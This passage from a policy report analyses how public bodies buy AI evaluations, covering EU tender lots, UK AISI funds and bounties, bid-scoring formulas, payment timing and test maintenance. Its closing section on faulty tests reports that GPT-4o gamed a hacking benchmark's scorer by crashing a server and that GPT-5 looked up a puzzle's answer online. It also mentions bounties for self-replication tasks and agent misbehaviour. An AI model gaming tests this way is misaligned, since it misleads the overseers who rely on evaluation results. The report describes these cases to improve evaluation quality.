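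The Commission's main purchase of AI evaluations was far above the threshold. In spring 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* put the total at €9,080,000 and reported that the tender was coming soon. Bids were due on 25 August 2025 (Werner, 2025, *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring*). The first contractors began work in January 2026, between four and five months after the deadline.

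The Commission divided the tender into six contracts, called lots, that suppliers could bid for separately. "CBRN" refers to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

| Lot | Budget | Contractors that have announced a role |
|---|---|---|
| 1. CBRN risks | €1.80 million | FAR.AI (lead), SecureBio, SaferAI and three subcontractors |
| 2. Cyber offence | €2.00 million | – |
| 3. Loss of control | €1.80 million | – |
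| 4. Harmful manipulation | €1.20 million | FAR.AI, as a subcontractor |
| 5. Sociotechnical risks | €1.20 million | Technopolis Group with TNO, Algorithm Audit and others |
| 6. Software for testing agents | €1.08 million | – |

The first five lots have nearly the same tasks. According to the European Commission's *Technical Assistance for AI Safety*, the contractor and the AI Office hold workshops to identify how harm could happen and which results should cause concern. The contractor then develops new tests that only the Commission may use, and fits suitable public tests into the same scheme. It also writes a standard procedure and report template, briefs the Commission regularly on new models and incidents, and carries out more complex work, such as red teaming or uplift studies, on request. The contractor for the sixth lot supplies the software, cloud support and methods for testing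 AI agents.

The private tests make sense for an enforcement body because AI companies can't train their models on them. But a company might argue that it can't defend itself against a result from a test it has never seen. If a case goes to court, the Commission will presumably have to show the company's lawyers at least some of the tasks.

I am less comfortable with the workshops, because the contractor helps decide which risks matter and where to set the thresholds, then builds the tests and perhaps runs them too. If it misunderstands a risk at the start, all its later work will contain the same mistake. The AI Office takes part in the workshops, but this helps only if its staff know enough to disagree with the contractor.

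A group led by FAR.AI, an American non-profit that researches AI safety, won the CBRN lot. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) lists SecureBio and SaferAI as partners, and GovAI, Nemesys Insights and Equistamp as subcontractors. The work runs for three years. FAR.AI will also do red teaming for whoever leads the manipulation lot. The consultancy Technopolis Group won the sociotechnical work, which lasts until the end of 2028, according to its *AI safety project work the European Commission’s AI Office* (2026). Its partners include the Dutch research organisation TNO and academics from Leiden and Oxford.

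None of the winners' announcements includes a contract price, so the budgets are only a guide. Even at the full €1.8 million, the CBRN lot pays €600,000 a year to six organisations. If they shared it equally, each would get €100,000 a year, enough for about one engineer. That seems a small budget for risk models, new private tests, red teaming and regular briefings on four kinds of weapon. The whole tender is worth roughly £8 million, while AISI's contract with Rethink Priorities alone is worth £5 million.

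Dividing the tender into lots let small specialists compete for work they understand, so a group of biologists could bid without knowing about election manipulation. However, the Commission has to make the work of up to six contractors fit together. The sixth lot creates a particular problem because the other contractors need to know early how its software works. If the contractor for that lot is late, the others may build tests for an interface that later changes.

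Ownership can also vary within a lot. Under the Commission's standard service contract, the EU owns new results, while the contractor keeps what it made before the contract and licenses the EU to use it. SecureBio (2026) plans to build custom tests for the Commission and to bring in existing ones such as its Virology Capabilities Test, which measures how well a model can solve practical problems in a virus laboratory. The Commission gets the existing test quickly, but other customers can get it too.

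Separate rules cover formal investigations of AI companies. Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, an online copy of the Commission's regulation, includes rules for choosing independent experts to evaluate a model. These rules took effect on 10 August 2026. The Commission could therefore use its contractors' tests but ask an independent expert to carry out the evaluation in a particular case.

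### American purchases and research agreements

American agencies buy most things under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, a rulebook that makes open competition the normal procedure. A losing bidder can protest to the Government Accountability Office, which has 100 days to decide, and the protest usually delays the contract. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to cut the rulebook down to what the law requires or what buyers really need. They rewrote it part by part that year, and agencies began using the new text under temporary exceptions before the formal rulemaking. In October 2025 the limit for simplified purchases rose from $250,000 to $350,000, which is well above the price of AISI's first set of tasks.

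For research, an agency can publish a broad agency announcement, which describes a problem and invites researchers to propose their own solutions. Scientific reviewers judge each proposal on its merits, and the agency doesn't have to rank the proposals against each other because they don't answer a common specification. This route would suit much of the research on evaluation methods, but it would be much less suitable for buying forty tasks in a fixed format, since the buyer could compare those bids directly.

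CAISI has bought biological evaluations from SecureBio. Little is publicly known about the purchase, because SecureBio mentions it only as an earlier award, without a date or value. The purchase means that two governments now depend partly on the same small group of biologists. The second buyer saves time and money, but any blind spot in SecureBio's method will affect both governments.

CAISI also works with outsiders through cooperative research and development agreements, or CRADAs. Under a CRADA, American law lets a federal laboratory contribute staff, equipment and facilities, but not money. The partner may contribute both money and staff. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) describes an agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit that writes open-source software for analysing data without its owner having to hand it over. CAISI and OpenMined will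 study how to evaluate models when the model, the data or the test has to stay confidential.

A CRADA is attractive to a centre with $10 million a year because it requires no procurement competition or payment. But CAISI can't reject the work and withhold the money, as it could under a contract. It also has to find a partner that wants to do the research for its own reasons. I expect CRADAs to work for shared software and methods, but to fail for the dull work of writing and maintaining hundreds of tasks.

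The Defense Department chose an arrangement closer to a framework agreement. In February 2022 its Joint Artificial Intelligence Center signed blanket purchase agreements for AI testing with 79 vendors, with a ceiling of $249 million. A blanket purchase agreement sets terms for later orders without guaranteeing any, so the ceiling isn't evidence that buyers spent much. Seventy-nine vendors seems like too many if the department wanted them to keep specialists available, because most could expect little or no work.

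The department can also pay for prototypes through "other transactions", agreements that most acquisition rules don't cover. Another presidential order in April 2025 directed the department to prefer these agreements where possible. If the department chose the supplier competitively and the prototype works, it can give the same supplier a larger production contract without a second competition. This is fast, but it makes the choice of the first supplier much more important.

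### Comparing the routes

Different routes suit different purchases, and the examples above measure different stretches of time. The table should be read with that in mind.

| Route | Time in a known case | Who can compete | Who usually owns the result | How far the buyer can steer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct award | 36 days from first notice to end of standstill (Mila) | Nobody else | Negotiable | A lot before signing |
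| Open tender | 4–5 months from bid deadline to start (EU) | Any eligible supplier | Usually the buyer | Little, unless the contract allows orders on request |
| Call-off | 12 days from bid deadline to start (Smarter Society) | Suppliers on the list | Depends on the list's standard terms | A lot, if the work comes in small orders |
| Framework agreement | At least 3½ months planned from first notice to tender (AISI) | Anyone at first, then only members | Depends on the agreement | A lot, through later call-offs |
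| Grant | 5 months for applications alone (Challenge Fund) | Eligible researchers | Usually the researchers | Little |
| Bounty | Depends on when good work arrives | Anyone who meets the rules | Depends on the published rules | Only through the criteria |

The differences in ownership are defaults, and a buyer can often change them. The standard American research contract gives the government unlimited rights in data that the contractor first produces under it, but the contractor can usually keep using the data. A buyer that wants to keep its tests secret needs the less common clause that restricts the contractor's reuse. Under American prize law, an agency can't take any rights in an entrant's invention without the entrant's written consent. A government that wants to own tests it gets through a bounty has to say so in the entry conditions. The public notices for Rethink Priorities' two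 British contracts don't cover ownership of the tests.

A public buyer with a steady need for evaluations should probably use an open list of suppliers and order work from it in small pieces. The buyer can then move quickly without predicting two years of research. Two or three suppliers should compete for each large order, because otherwise the arrangement slowly turns into a series of direct awards.

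An ordinary British framework agreement can keep new evaluators out for up to four years. The Act also allows open frameworks, which can last eight years if the buyer lets new suppliers in at least once during the first three years and again within five years after that. Three years is still a long time in AI evaluation, so a dynamic market is a better fit.

I would keep direct awards for small, urgent jobs and for unique suppliers. The consumer-protection ministry might give one to a company that owns the only realistic copy of an airline booking system. A grant is better for basic research on methods, since the researchers often understand the problem better than the official who would write the specification. An open tender makes most sense for a large, well-defined job that can wait half a year.

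### Scoring the bids

AISI's weights of 70 for quality, 20 for price and 10 for social value seem to put quality well ahead of price. But the effect of these weights depends on the formula that turns prices into points, which the award notice doesn't give. A common British method gives the cheapest bid full marks. Every other bid receives

*price points = 20 × lowest price ÷ the bidder's price*.

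Suppose a specialist laboratory offers to build the ministry's flight-booking evaluation for £1 million and a consultancy offers to do it for £800,000. The ministry's experts give the laboratory 80 out of 100 for quality and the consultancy 75. Both get 60 for social value, which covers benefits such as apprenticeships and local jobs.

| | Laboratory (£1 million) | Consultancy (£800,000) |
|---|---|---|
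| Quality, out of 70 | 56.0 | 52.5 |
| Price, out of 20 | 16.0 | 20.0 |
| Social value, out of 10 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| **Total** | **78.0** | **78.5** |

The consultancy wins narrowly. Its lower price earns it four more points than the laboratory, and each mark for quality is worth 0.7 points, so the price difference can offset a quality gap of up to 4 ÷ 0.7, or about 5.7 marks out of 100. The laboratory would have won if the experts had given it 81 for quality instead of 80.

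The lowest bid can offset a deficit of 28.6 × *d* quality marks against a rival, where *d* is the fraction by which it is cheaper. Even a bid of zero could make up only 28.6 marks. The formula therefore protects quality when the experts see large differences in quality between bids, but not when they are choosing between two decent ones.

Experts often can't mark bids as precisely as this scoring requires. British buyers commonly score each answer in steps such as 50, 75 or 100. If one question counts for a fifth of the quality score, moving a bidder from 75 to 100 adds five marks to that score, or 3.5 points to the total when quality is weighted at 70%. One persuasive panel member can therefore change the result almost as much as a £200,000 difference in price. The experts should mark the bids separately before they discuss them. The ministry could also ask each bidder for a finished sample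 task, because a well-written proposal is weak evidence that someone can build a good test.

Social value can also decide a close competition, and central departments normally have to give it at least 10 per cent of the score. Its full ten points equal about 14 quality marks, and a 40-mark gap in social value is worth as much as the 20 per cent price cut. A large consultancy with a practised answer about apprenticeships may score higher here than a five-person laboratory, regardless of their expertise in AI.

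The formula also allows a bid with no chance of winning to change which of the other bidders wins. Suppose a third company bids £400,000 and gets only 40 for quality, for a total of 54 points. Because its bid is now the cheapest, the laboratory's price score falls from 16 to 8 and the consultancy's from 20 to 10. The consultancy's lead on price shrinks from four points to two, and the laboratory now wins by 70 to 68.5, although neither has changed its bid. With 18 bidders, at least one unusually low price is quite likely. The ministry can reduce the problem by setting a minimum quality mark and removing bids below it before calculating the price scores.

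Other formulas give different results. Under one alternative, a bid loses a percentage of the price points equal to the percentage by which it exceeds the lowest price. The laboratory's price is 25 per cent above the consultancy's, so it gets 15 points, and the consultancy's lower price offsets about 7.1 quality marks. If the ministry instead divided quality by price and ignored social value, the consultancy could score as low as 64 for quality and still tie with the laboratory. Buyers should test the formula on some invented bids before choosing the weights.

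There is a good case for removing most of the price competition from evaluation contracts. The ministry could announce a budget of £1 million, fix the number of days of elicitation and the amount of computing, and compare bids on the quality of the work offered for that money. Otherwise, the consultancy's £200,000 saving may come from cutting the effort that the ministry finds hardest to check. A fixed budget also removes the reward for finding a cheaper way to do the same work. The ministry can restore some of that incentive by letting bidders offer extra tasks or a larger human comparison group, provided that its experts judge whether the extras are worth having.

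## Running a fund that pays many evaluators

Running a fund means negotiating, supervising and paying for dozens of small agreements, while a procurement competition usually ends with one contract with one supplier. A public buyer might accept the extra work because many people who could write a good test would never bid for a £950,000 contract. A doctoral student or a two-person security firm might still write one good task for £9,000.

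From October 2024, AISI tried several versions of a fund that pays many evaluators. Its documents show fairly clearly how it planned to pay people, but they contain much less about what it got for the money.

### The Evaluation Sourcing Fund

The fund's full name appears in Stotles' *AISI Evaluation Sourcing Fund Administration*, a commercial copy of the award notice. In the original notice on Contracts Finder, AISI mentioned tests of dangerous capabilities as well as its research on refusals (whether models turn down harmful requests) and jailbreaks (tricks that get around refusals). It didn't say whether the fund would also pay for that research.

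The contract ran from 21 October 2024, the day AISI awarded it, to 31 March 2025. Smarter Society had those 23 weeks to find evaluators, sign agreements with them, collect their work and pay them. In Enterprise League's *Smarter Society*, a company directory entry, the company calls itself one of the UK's leading grant administrators and describes its own software for handling applications.

The entry doesn't mention any expertise in AI, but an administrator may not need it if the buyer's own experts choose the designs and decide which tests are good enough. (The American cancer-testing programme of the 1970s gave its main contractor a much larger role.)

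The biggest gap in the notice is that it doesn't show how the £2.3 million was split between Smarter Society's fee and payments to evaluators. The fee is very unlikely to have been the whole sum, although DSIT described the contract as "for the administration of this evaluation fund". At £600 per person per day, £2.3 million would have paid for 34 full-time administrators over the contract's 113 working days. The government paid £2.48 million for a partner to design and administer its Smart Data Challenge Prize over 18 months, according to Contracts Finder (2023). If both sums were pure fees, AISI's fund would have cost about three times as much per month to run.

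So the £2.3 million probably includes money that Smarter Society passed on to evaluators. A fee of 10 per cent would leave them £2.07 million, and a fee of 20 per cent would leave £1.84 million. DSIT did not publish a fee, the number of evaluations or the evaluators' names.

DSIT also published the notice 353 days after the award and more than six months after the contract ended, so an evaluator who first heard of the fund from the notice was much too late to apply. DSIT's monthly lists of its payments above £25,000 are the natural place to look for what it actually paid Smarter Society. But they cover only the department's own spending, so they can't show how much the company passed on, or to whom. DSIT could have answered most of these questions by adding the fee and the number of accepted tests to the notice.

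### Capgemini and the wider market

Two months after hiring Smarter Society, AISI hired the consultancy Capgemini for £1.875 million. According to Contracts Finder (2025), AISI wanted to "stimulate the wider safety research marketplace", partly by contracting a series of partners to develop evaluations. Capgemini was to be its "Strategic Business Partner" in this effort from 19 December 2024 to 31 March 2025.

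This comes to about £18,000 per calendar day. Again, the notice doesn't show whether Capgemini kept the money or paid some of it to the partners. The two contracts overlap because both were supposed to bring in outsiders to build evaluations. DSIT didn't explain how it divided the work between them. Perhaps Smarter Society handled small awards while Capgemini looked for larger suppliers.

Paying to develop a market can be sensible when there are few suppliers, but it is hard to tell whether the money worked. The 18 bids for AISI's research contract in July 2025 are consistent with success, but AISI had also run a bounty and an industry day by then, and the field was growing anyway.

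Both contracts were worth less than half the maximum in their notices. DSIT gave a range of £0 to £5.3 million for the fund and £0 to £4.5 million for Capgemini's work, and awarded 43 and 42 per cent of those maximums. BidStats' *AISI Safeguard Surveys Partner* (2024) shows a similar gap in a smaller contract with the British AI company Faculty, which was worth £298,000 out of a possible £900,000. DSIT may have wanted room to extend the contracts if they went well. The £5.3 million is a ceiling and shouldn't be described as the size of the fund.

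### AISI's bounty, step by step

On 5 November 2024, two weeks after the fund's contract began, the AI Security Institute announced a bounty for tests of what models can do without human help, such as copying themselves across the internet. The institute also offered to buy or license agent scaffolds.

Applicants first sent AISI a design for a task, such as a simulation in which an agent must rent a server and install a copy of itself there. AISI moved the deadline from 30 November to 14 December because more people were interested than it had expected. Applicants could ask questions at two online sessions in November, and AISI offered to introduce them to others with similar ideas.

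A member of AISI's technical staff then reads her proposal. AISI planned to send feedback between 15 December and 19 January, and could approve early proposals sooner. If AISI approves her proposal, the engineer receives £2,000 for computing and agrees a delivery date. AISI also tries to tell her how likely she is to receive the full payment.

The evaluator builds the task and gets comments from AISI along the way. AISI hoped to have most of the work by 15 February 2025 and accepted nothing after 15 March.

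The finished task has to meet AISI's published standard. *Autonomous Systems Evaluation Standard*, by Black, Arbeid and colleagues, requires automatic scoring and evidence that a model or a person could complete at least one item, among other things. The task has to pass a set of automated checks before the engineer invites a reviewer from AISI. If the reviewer approves the task, AISI adds it to its private collection and takes over maintenance.

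She gets paid only after that. AISI expected to pay £100 to £200 per hour of development, or £3,000 to £15,000 for a successful task, and more for exceptional work. At £150 an hour, a task that took 60 hours would earn her £9,000.

An hourly rate is a slightly odd way to price a bounty, because AISI can't see how long anyone worked. It presumably has to estimate how long the task should take, which is probably better than using timesheets, since those would reward slow programmers. The payment also depends on the reviewer's judgment of quality, so it remains uncertain until the end.

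The fund may have paid for the bounty. The last submissions were due 16 days before Smarter Society's contract ended, and the fund and the bounty were both meant to enlarge AISI's suite. But AISI didn't mention the bounty when it announced the fund, or the fund when it announced the bounty, and it could have paid the winners from its own budget. Without a payment record or a statement from AISI, the connection is only a guess.

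AISI doesn't seem to have published the number of submissions it accepted either. The closest public comparison is a bounty for examples of AI agents misbehaving, which ran for five weeks in August and September 2025. *Misalignment Bounty* (Turtayev, Fedorova and colleagues, 2025) reported 295 submissions and nine awards, a success rate of 3 per cent. AISI's rate among people who built a task was probably much higher, because its staff had already rejected the weak designs. Submitting an example of misbehaviour can also take far less work than submitting a tested evaluation, so such a contest would attract more hopeless entries.

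### When the money arrives

Grants can pay for larger and less predictable work. AISI's Challenge Fund totalled £5 million, according to BABL AI's *UK Launches £5M AI Security Challenge Fund to Tackle Critical Risks* (2025). That was enough for 25 grants of £200,000 or 100 of £50,000. Universities, other research bodies and non-profits could apply, but companies could not.

Applying could take months. UK AISI's *AISI Challenge Fund* allowed up to 12 weeks to shortlist applicants from short initial applications. Shortlisted applicants then improved their proposals with an AISI researcher, and the final decision could take another 12 weeks. Contracts Finder (2025) gives 1 August 2025 as the closing date. A team that applied that day and spent four weeks on its full application might not have received a final decision until 13 February 2026.

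AISI normally paid the grant at the end of the project, after approving a final report. It would consider part payments for some projects, but only for work the team had already done.

The Alignment Project, which AISI launched later in 2025, funds research on making AI systems act as people intend. Its backers include the Canadian and Australian governments, philanthropic funders and AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. It started with £15 million, according to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025). UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* reports that it eventually awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects. That averages roughly £450,000 per project. Individual grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, and AISI could also offer computing resources and advice from its own researchers.

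Under its standard agreement, DSIT pays monthly for the projects it funds itself. This is much better for a small team than waiting until the end of the project, but the team still has to do each month's work and pay for it before DSIT pays. The team has to send its claim by the tenth working day of the following month, and DSIT pays within 30 days of approving the claim.

These delays add up. Suppose a project lasts six months and costs £20,000 a month, mostly in salaries that the team pays on the last day of each month. The team claims on the last permitted day, and the buyer takes a week to approve the claim and another 30 days to pay.

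| When the buyer pays | Most money the team must advance |
|---|---|
| Everything at the end | £120,000 |
| Half after three months, half at the end | £80,000 |
| Every month, after the work | £40,000 |
| Every month, before the work | £0 |

Paying at the end favours applicants with savings, who may not be the best at evaluating AI. A university can usually find £120,000 for a few months, but a three-person non-profit probably can't, and a bank has little reason to lend against a report that AISI hasn't approved yet. The bounty has a milder version of this problem, because the engineer works about 60 hours before she knows whether she will be paid.

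If the government pays late, it loses nothing when a team disappears or delivers nonsense, and Treasury rules discourage departments from paying before the money is needed. But paying late works against the fund if it drives away the small specialists the fund was meant to reach. If each small team received a £40,000 advance and one in twenty vanished with it, the average loss would be £2,000 per grant. For most projects, that seems a reasonable price for a wider choice of applicants.

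AISI recommended that Alignment Project work it funded directly last four to six months, and that projects in the programme generally last 6 to 24 months. The start date affects who can apply. At a webinar, one applicant objected that projects had to start within two weeks of a decision around 19 November, which left no time to recruit. A team with researchers already free could start in time, but few good teams have spare staff.

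DSIT also shortened the notice period for ending a grant from three months to 30 working days, and it can reduce a grant after a review. These terms give AISI flexibility, but a small employer that has hired someone for a year bears the risk.

### What £2.3 million would buy

AISI hasn't published the fund's results, so an invented budget is used here to show what such a fund could achieve. In this example, the administrator keeps 10 per cent of the £2.3 million, leaving £2.07 million. The buyer uses the bounty's terms, so everyone who builds a task gets £2,000 for computing. Builders get £9,000 for each accepted task, the middle of AISI's range.

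If the buyer accepts half of the finished tasks, it pays for two lots of computing for each task it keeps. An accepted task then costs £9,000 + 2 × £2,000 = £13,000, and the fund buys about 159 of them. More generally, if the buyer accepts a share *a* of the tasks that people build,

*cost per accepted task = £9,000 + £2,000 ÷ a*.

This formula omits the time the buyer's own experts spend reading designs, answering questions and reviewing the finished work. Suppose this takes 20 hours for each entrant who builds a task, including time spent on designs that go no further. At the full cost of £144,000 a year assumed earlier, an in-house expert who works 1,600 hours a year costs £90 an hour, which adds £1,800 per entrant. The last two columns of the table show the result if the fund pays for this time.

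| Share accepted | Cost per accepted task | Tasks bought | Cost including reviewers | Tasks bought including reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | £11,667 | 177 | £14,067 | 147 |
| 50% | £13,000 | 159 | £16,600 | 124 |
| 25% | £17,000 | 121 | £24,200 | 85 |
| 10% | £29,000 | 71 | £47,000 | 44 |

The acceptance rate matters more than the administrator's fee. If the fee doubled to 20 per cent, the fund would buy 18 fewer tasks, or 141, at a 50 per cent acceptance rate. If the acceptance rate fell from 50 to 25 per cent, it would lose 38 tasks, even before counting the reviewers. Writing a clear call for proposals is therefore a better use of a buyer's effort than negotiating hard over the fee.

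The buyer may run out of reviewers before it runs out of money. To get 159 accepted tasks, it needs 318 entrants to build one each, which takes up 6,360 hours of reviewers' time. A reviewer who works 30 hours a week for all 23 weeks provides 690 hours, so the buyer needs about nine reviewers. With only three, it can handle about 103 entrants and accept 51 tasks. That costs £665,000 in computing and bounties and leaves £1.4 million unspent.

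Buying tasks also compares less well with building them in-house than it did in the earlier example, where a four-person team cost £700,000 a year and buying cost £200,000 plus the price of the tasks. At £13,000 per accepted task, buying is cheaper only for up to 38 tasks a year. The fund makes more sense when the buyer wants variety, or far more tasks in one winter than its staff could write.

### Money that expires on 31 March

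British departments receive their budgets for financial years that end on 31 March, and they can't freely keep unspent money. The contracts with Smarter Society, Capgemini and Faculty, together worth about £4.5 million, all ended on 31 March 2025.

The deadline is especially awkward for a bounty, because the buyer can't control when good work will be ready. The last day for submissions, 15 March 2025, was a Saturday, which left 11 working days in the month. In the invented budget, suppose a third of the 318 entrants submit on the last day and each final review takes six hours. Ten reviewers would then have to do little else until 31 March. If the buyer has only three, they will probably approve tasks that they would have sent back if they had more time.

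Jeffrey Liebman and Neale Mahoney found in 2017 that American federal agencies spent almost five times as much in the last week of the financial year as in an average week. The computing projects they bought that week also got substantially lower quality ratings. As with those projects, a rushed buyer can't easily see the faults in an evaluation.

A buyer can detect the problem by comparing monthly acceptance rates. If reviewers accept 40 per cent of tasks in January and 80 per cent in late March, the entrants probably haven't improved enough to explain the rise. Earlier deadlines help, but the best remedy is a budget that continues into the next year. AISI has used longer contracts. Its agreement with Frontier Economics runs until 13 January 2027, according to Contracts Finder (2025), so the researchers can finish a project in April without losing the money.

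Sometimes the buyer should spend less. Fifty-one good tasks and £1.4 million returned to the Treasury would be better than 159 tasks of which a hundred don't work. Officials may find this hard to accept because an underspend can look like failure and make next year's budget harder to defend.

### Duplicated tasks

A fund that publishes a list of ideas it wants will receive several versions of the most obvious one. Each version may be well made and pass every check, so reviewers who look at one task at a time won't notice the duplication.

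It shows up in the results, because models tend to pass or fail all the near-copies together. Suppose the buyer's 159 tasks fall into groups of four similar ones, and the results within a group have a correlation of 0.8, where 0 means no relation and 1 means identical results. A standard formula gives the number of independent tasks that would carry the same information:

*159 ÷ (1 + (4 − 1) × 0.8) ≈ 47*.

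The buyer has paid £2.07 million for the equivalent of 47 tasks, or about £44,000 each. Some overlap is useful because a task may be faulty, but four versions of each task is too many.

AISI's offer to introduce applicants with similar ideas probably helped a little, although applicants had to ask for it. A buyer could also keep a short public register of the designs it has approved, and tell later applicants when a topic is full. If the topics are too sensitive to publish, staff can keep the register private and compare each new design with it before anyone starts building. The check has to happen then because the engineer who built the fourth version did nothing wrong and should still be paid her £9,000.

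### Queues for review

AISI extended the deadline for its bounty because it was pleased with the interest, but more interest also gives the same staff more designs to read. When they fall behind, the first sign is a longer wait for answers. Engineers who hear nothing for a month take other work, starting with those who have the best alternatives.

Arcadia Impact, a non-profit that AISI has paid since January 2025, has had this problem. It runs Inspect Evals, a public collection of more than 90 evaluations to which volunteers contribute. In *Inspect Evals*, an appeal for money that autumn, Arcadia Impact said that reviewing contributions was a growing part of the work. The team aimed to give a first response within three days. It calculated that it needed at least 68 hours of engineering time, apparently per week, to meet that target more than 80 per cent of the time, and expected to have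 less than 45.

Arcadia had asked AISI for enough money to increase its staff from the equivalent of 1.5 full-time people to 3. Instead its capacity fell to 1.2, partly because AISI's budget was tight and partly because the price now had to include 20 per cent VAT. A contractor that must pay VAT out of a fixed total keeps five-sixths of the money, or £50,000 of a £60,000 contract. Arcadia asked private donors for $50,000 to cover the gap. This evidence comes from Arcadia, which had a reason to stress the shortage because it was asking for money, but its figures are specific and the VAT effect is simple arithmetic.

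A buyer can avoid much of this by counting its reviewers' hours before deciding how many people may build a task. Automated checks also save time, because reviewers don't have to look at code that doesn't run. The fund could pay outside experts to do some first reviews, provided they aren't competing for the same bounty. A tenth of the money left after the fee, £207,000, would buy 2,300 hours at £90 an hour. In the example with three reviewers, this would more than double the number of tasks the buyer could handle.

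### Unpaid work

The engineer earns her £150 an hour only if her work is accepted. With a 50 per cent chance of acceptance, she can expect £75 an hour on average, and with a 25 per cent chance, £37.50. The £2,000 for computing doesn't change this, since she spends it on running models. A skilled contractor with paying clients will probably decline, so the bounty attracts people who are between jobs, want to impress AISI or enjoy the work. Some of them are very good, but a government can't rely on them to take part every year.

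The warning sign would be many people getting their designs approved and then never submitting anything. AISI would have particular reason to worry if the most experienced people were dropping out, and it could ask those who did why they stopped.

AISI's early review and its advice about the chances of success reduce the risk at little cost. The buyer could go further and pay £3,000 for a task that an engineer finished competently but that AISI didn't want, for example because models solved it too easily. If AISI accepted half the tasks and the buyer paid £3,000 for each of the rest, an accepted task would cost £16,000 instead of £13,000, and the fund would buy 129 tasks instead of 159.

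The payment would be worthwhile only if it attracted better entrants. If it raised the acceptance rate to 75 per cent, an accepted task would cost £12,667 and the fund would buy 163 tasks, slightly more than before. But it could also attract people who do the minimum to collect the £3,000, so the buyer has to withhold it for careless work.

### Ownership and upkeep

Under British law, a freelancer who writes code for a client normally keeps the copyright, even after being paid, unless she signs it over in writing. If the government pays her through a fund administrator, she may have an agreement only with the administrator. Unless that agreement transfers the copyright to the government, or obliges the administrator to do so, the government may own only a copy of the code. Her employer may also have a claim to the copyright if she wrote the task as part of her job.

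DSIT's notice about the fund doesn't cover ownership, and AISI put the bounty's terms in a separate document. For agent scaffolds, AISI was willing to buy the rights or take a licence. A licence is often enough for a scaffold because the owner can sell it to several customers without reducing its value, but a secret test loses value if an AI developer gets hold of it.

The parties usually discover unclear terms only when the engineer wants to publish her task or sell it to a developer. The buyer should settle these terms before the engineer starts building. The agreement should also list any code she brings. DSIT's grant agreement covers such code under "Background IPRs", a category for what each side owned before the project or made separately from it.

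The fund also needs a rule for rejected tasks. The engineer should keep them, since she wasn't paid for them, but AISI's staff have seen her idea and may later build something similar. A dated record of AISI's own plans would help settle any dispute over who thought of it first.

Whoever owns a test also has to repair it. Arcadia reported that some evaluations stopped working when Hugging Face's widely used data library moved to version 4.0.0. Others can start giving different results without anyone noticing, which is worse because the buyer may mistake the change for an improvement in the model. Staff at AISI and CAISI told Arcadia that they repeated quality checks themselves because they didn't fully trust the public versions.

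AISI asked its contributors to write maintenance notes, but someone still has to be paid to do the repairs after the fund closes. In the invented budget, the buyer could reserve another tenth of the £2.07 million for upkeep and buy 143 tasks instead of 159. The £207,000 would pay for about 16 hours of work on each task at £90 an hour. Those hours might cover two or three years of upkeep for simple tasks, but probably much less for tasks that depend on complicated simulated networks.

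## Checking that delivered evaluations work

An engineer delivers forty flight-booking tasks to the consumer-protection ministry, which has to decide whether to pay for them. It can't accept the tasks just because all the code runs, since a faulty test also produces a plausible score. For example, a wrong answer key can make a model that can do the task look like one that can't.

### What can go wrong

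An evaluation's scoring can reject correct answers. SWE-bench Verified is a widely used set of 500 programming problems from real open-source projects. The model has to change the code so that hidden tests pass. In one problem, it has to make a diagram tool recognise Python's type hints. The hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description doesn't mention, so a model that writes a working solution with a different function name fails. In another problem, the description covers only one of three related bugs, but the tests check all three. Both examples come from OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

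A loophole in an evaluation can let a model pass without the skill being tested. On CVE-Bench, a test of hacking ability, an agent has to attack a server through a specific known flaw. CAISI found that GPT-4o had instead flooded a server with random data until the server stopped responding. The automatic scorer checked only whether the server was down, so GPT-4o got credit.

A model may have seen a test's answers in training. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, reproduced parts of a SWE-bench Verified problem and its exact solution when given only the problem's identification code. An agent may also find answers during the test, even if the test is newer than the model. CAISI found that GPT-5 had downloaded a write-up of a hacking puzzle and submitted the answer from it.

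Some tasks are impossible. If a task is to book a flight from Leeds that lands before three, and the mock airline has no such flight, every agent will fail. A limit on the number of steps can also make a task impossible, since some models use a step to plan before they act.

Finally, the evaluator may put too little effort into drawing out the model's ability. The LessWrong forum post *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* reports that in early 2025 the research organisation Epoch AI measured a score of 11 per cent for OpenAI's o3-mini on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. OpenAI's own figure was 32 per cent. The post quotes Epoch as suggesting that OpenAI may have used a better scaffold, more computing or a different selection of problems. Inspecting the problems would not have revealed the gap.

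Overly strict scoring, impossible tasks and weak elicitation make a model look less capable than it is, while loopholes and leaks make it look more capable. An evaluation with all of these faults can still give a roughly correct score if the errors happen to cancel out.

### How common the faults are

Three audits from 2026 give some idea of the fault rate in tests that had plenty of money and attention.

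| Test | What the auditors examined | Faulty | What the figure describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 138 of 500 problems, chosen because a strong model kept failing them | At least 82 (59.4%) | Only those 138 |
| SWE-bench Pro | All 731 public tasks by software, then 286 suspicious ones in depth | 200 to 249 (27–34%) | The public tasks |
| FrontierMath | All 350 problems | 147 (42%) | The whole original set |

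OpenAI built SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to remove faulty problems from an older test. Three engineers reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500. For the 2026 audit, it picked the 138 that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers examined each one. About a third of the 138 had tests that were too strict about details, and nearly a fifth had tests for things the problem description left out.

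The 59.4 per cent is therefore weak evidence about the other 362 problems. If all of those were sound, the rate for the whole set would be 82 out of 500, or 16.4 per cent. The true rate is probably higher, because the engineers didn't review the problems that o3 solves easily, and those can still have loopholes. OpenAI searched the whole set for leaked answers but didn't report how many problems were affected.

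OpenAI recommended that everyone move to SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes how software screened every public task and flagged 286 as suspicious. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of these broken, while panels of five engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that roughly 30 per cent of the public tasks were broken. This is a fair estimate because the screening covered all of them, though people didn't examine the 445 tasks that the software passed.

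OpenAI reported that leading models had scored 80.3 per cent on those tasks. If 30 per cent of the tasks were impossible, no model could have scored above 70 per cent. So either models passed some broken tasks through loopholes, leaks or good guesses, or OpenAI counted some passable tasks as broken.

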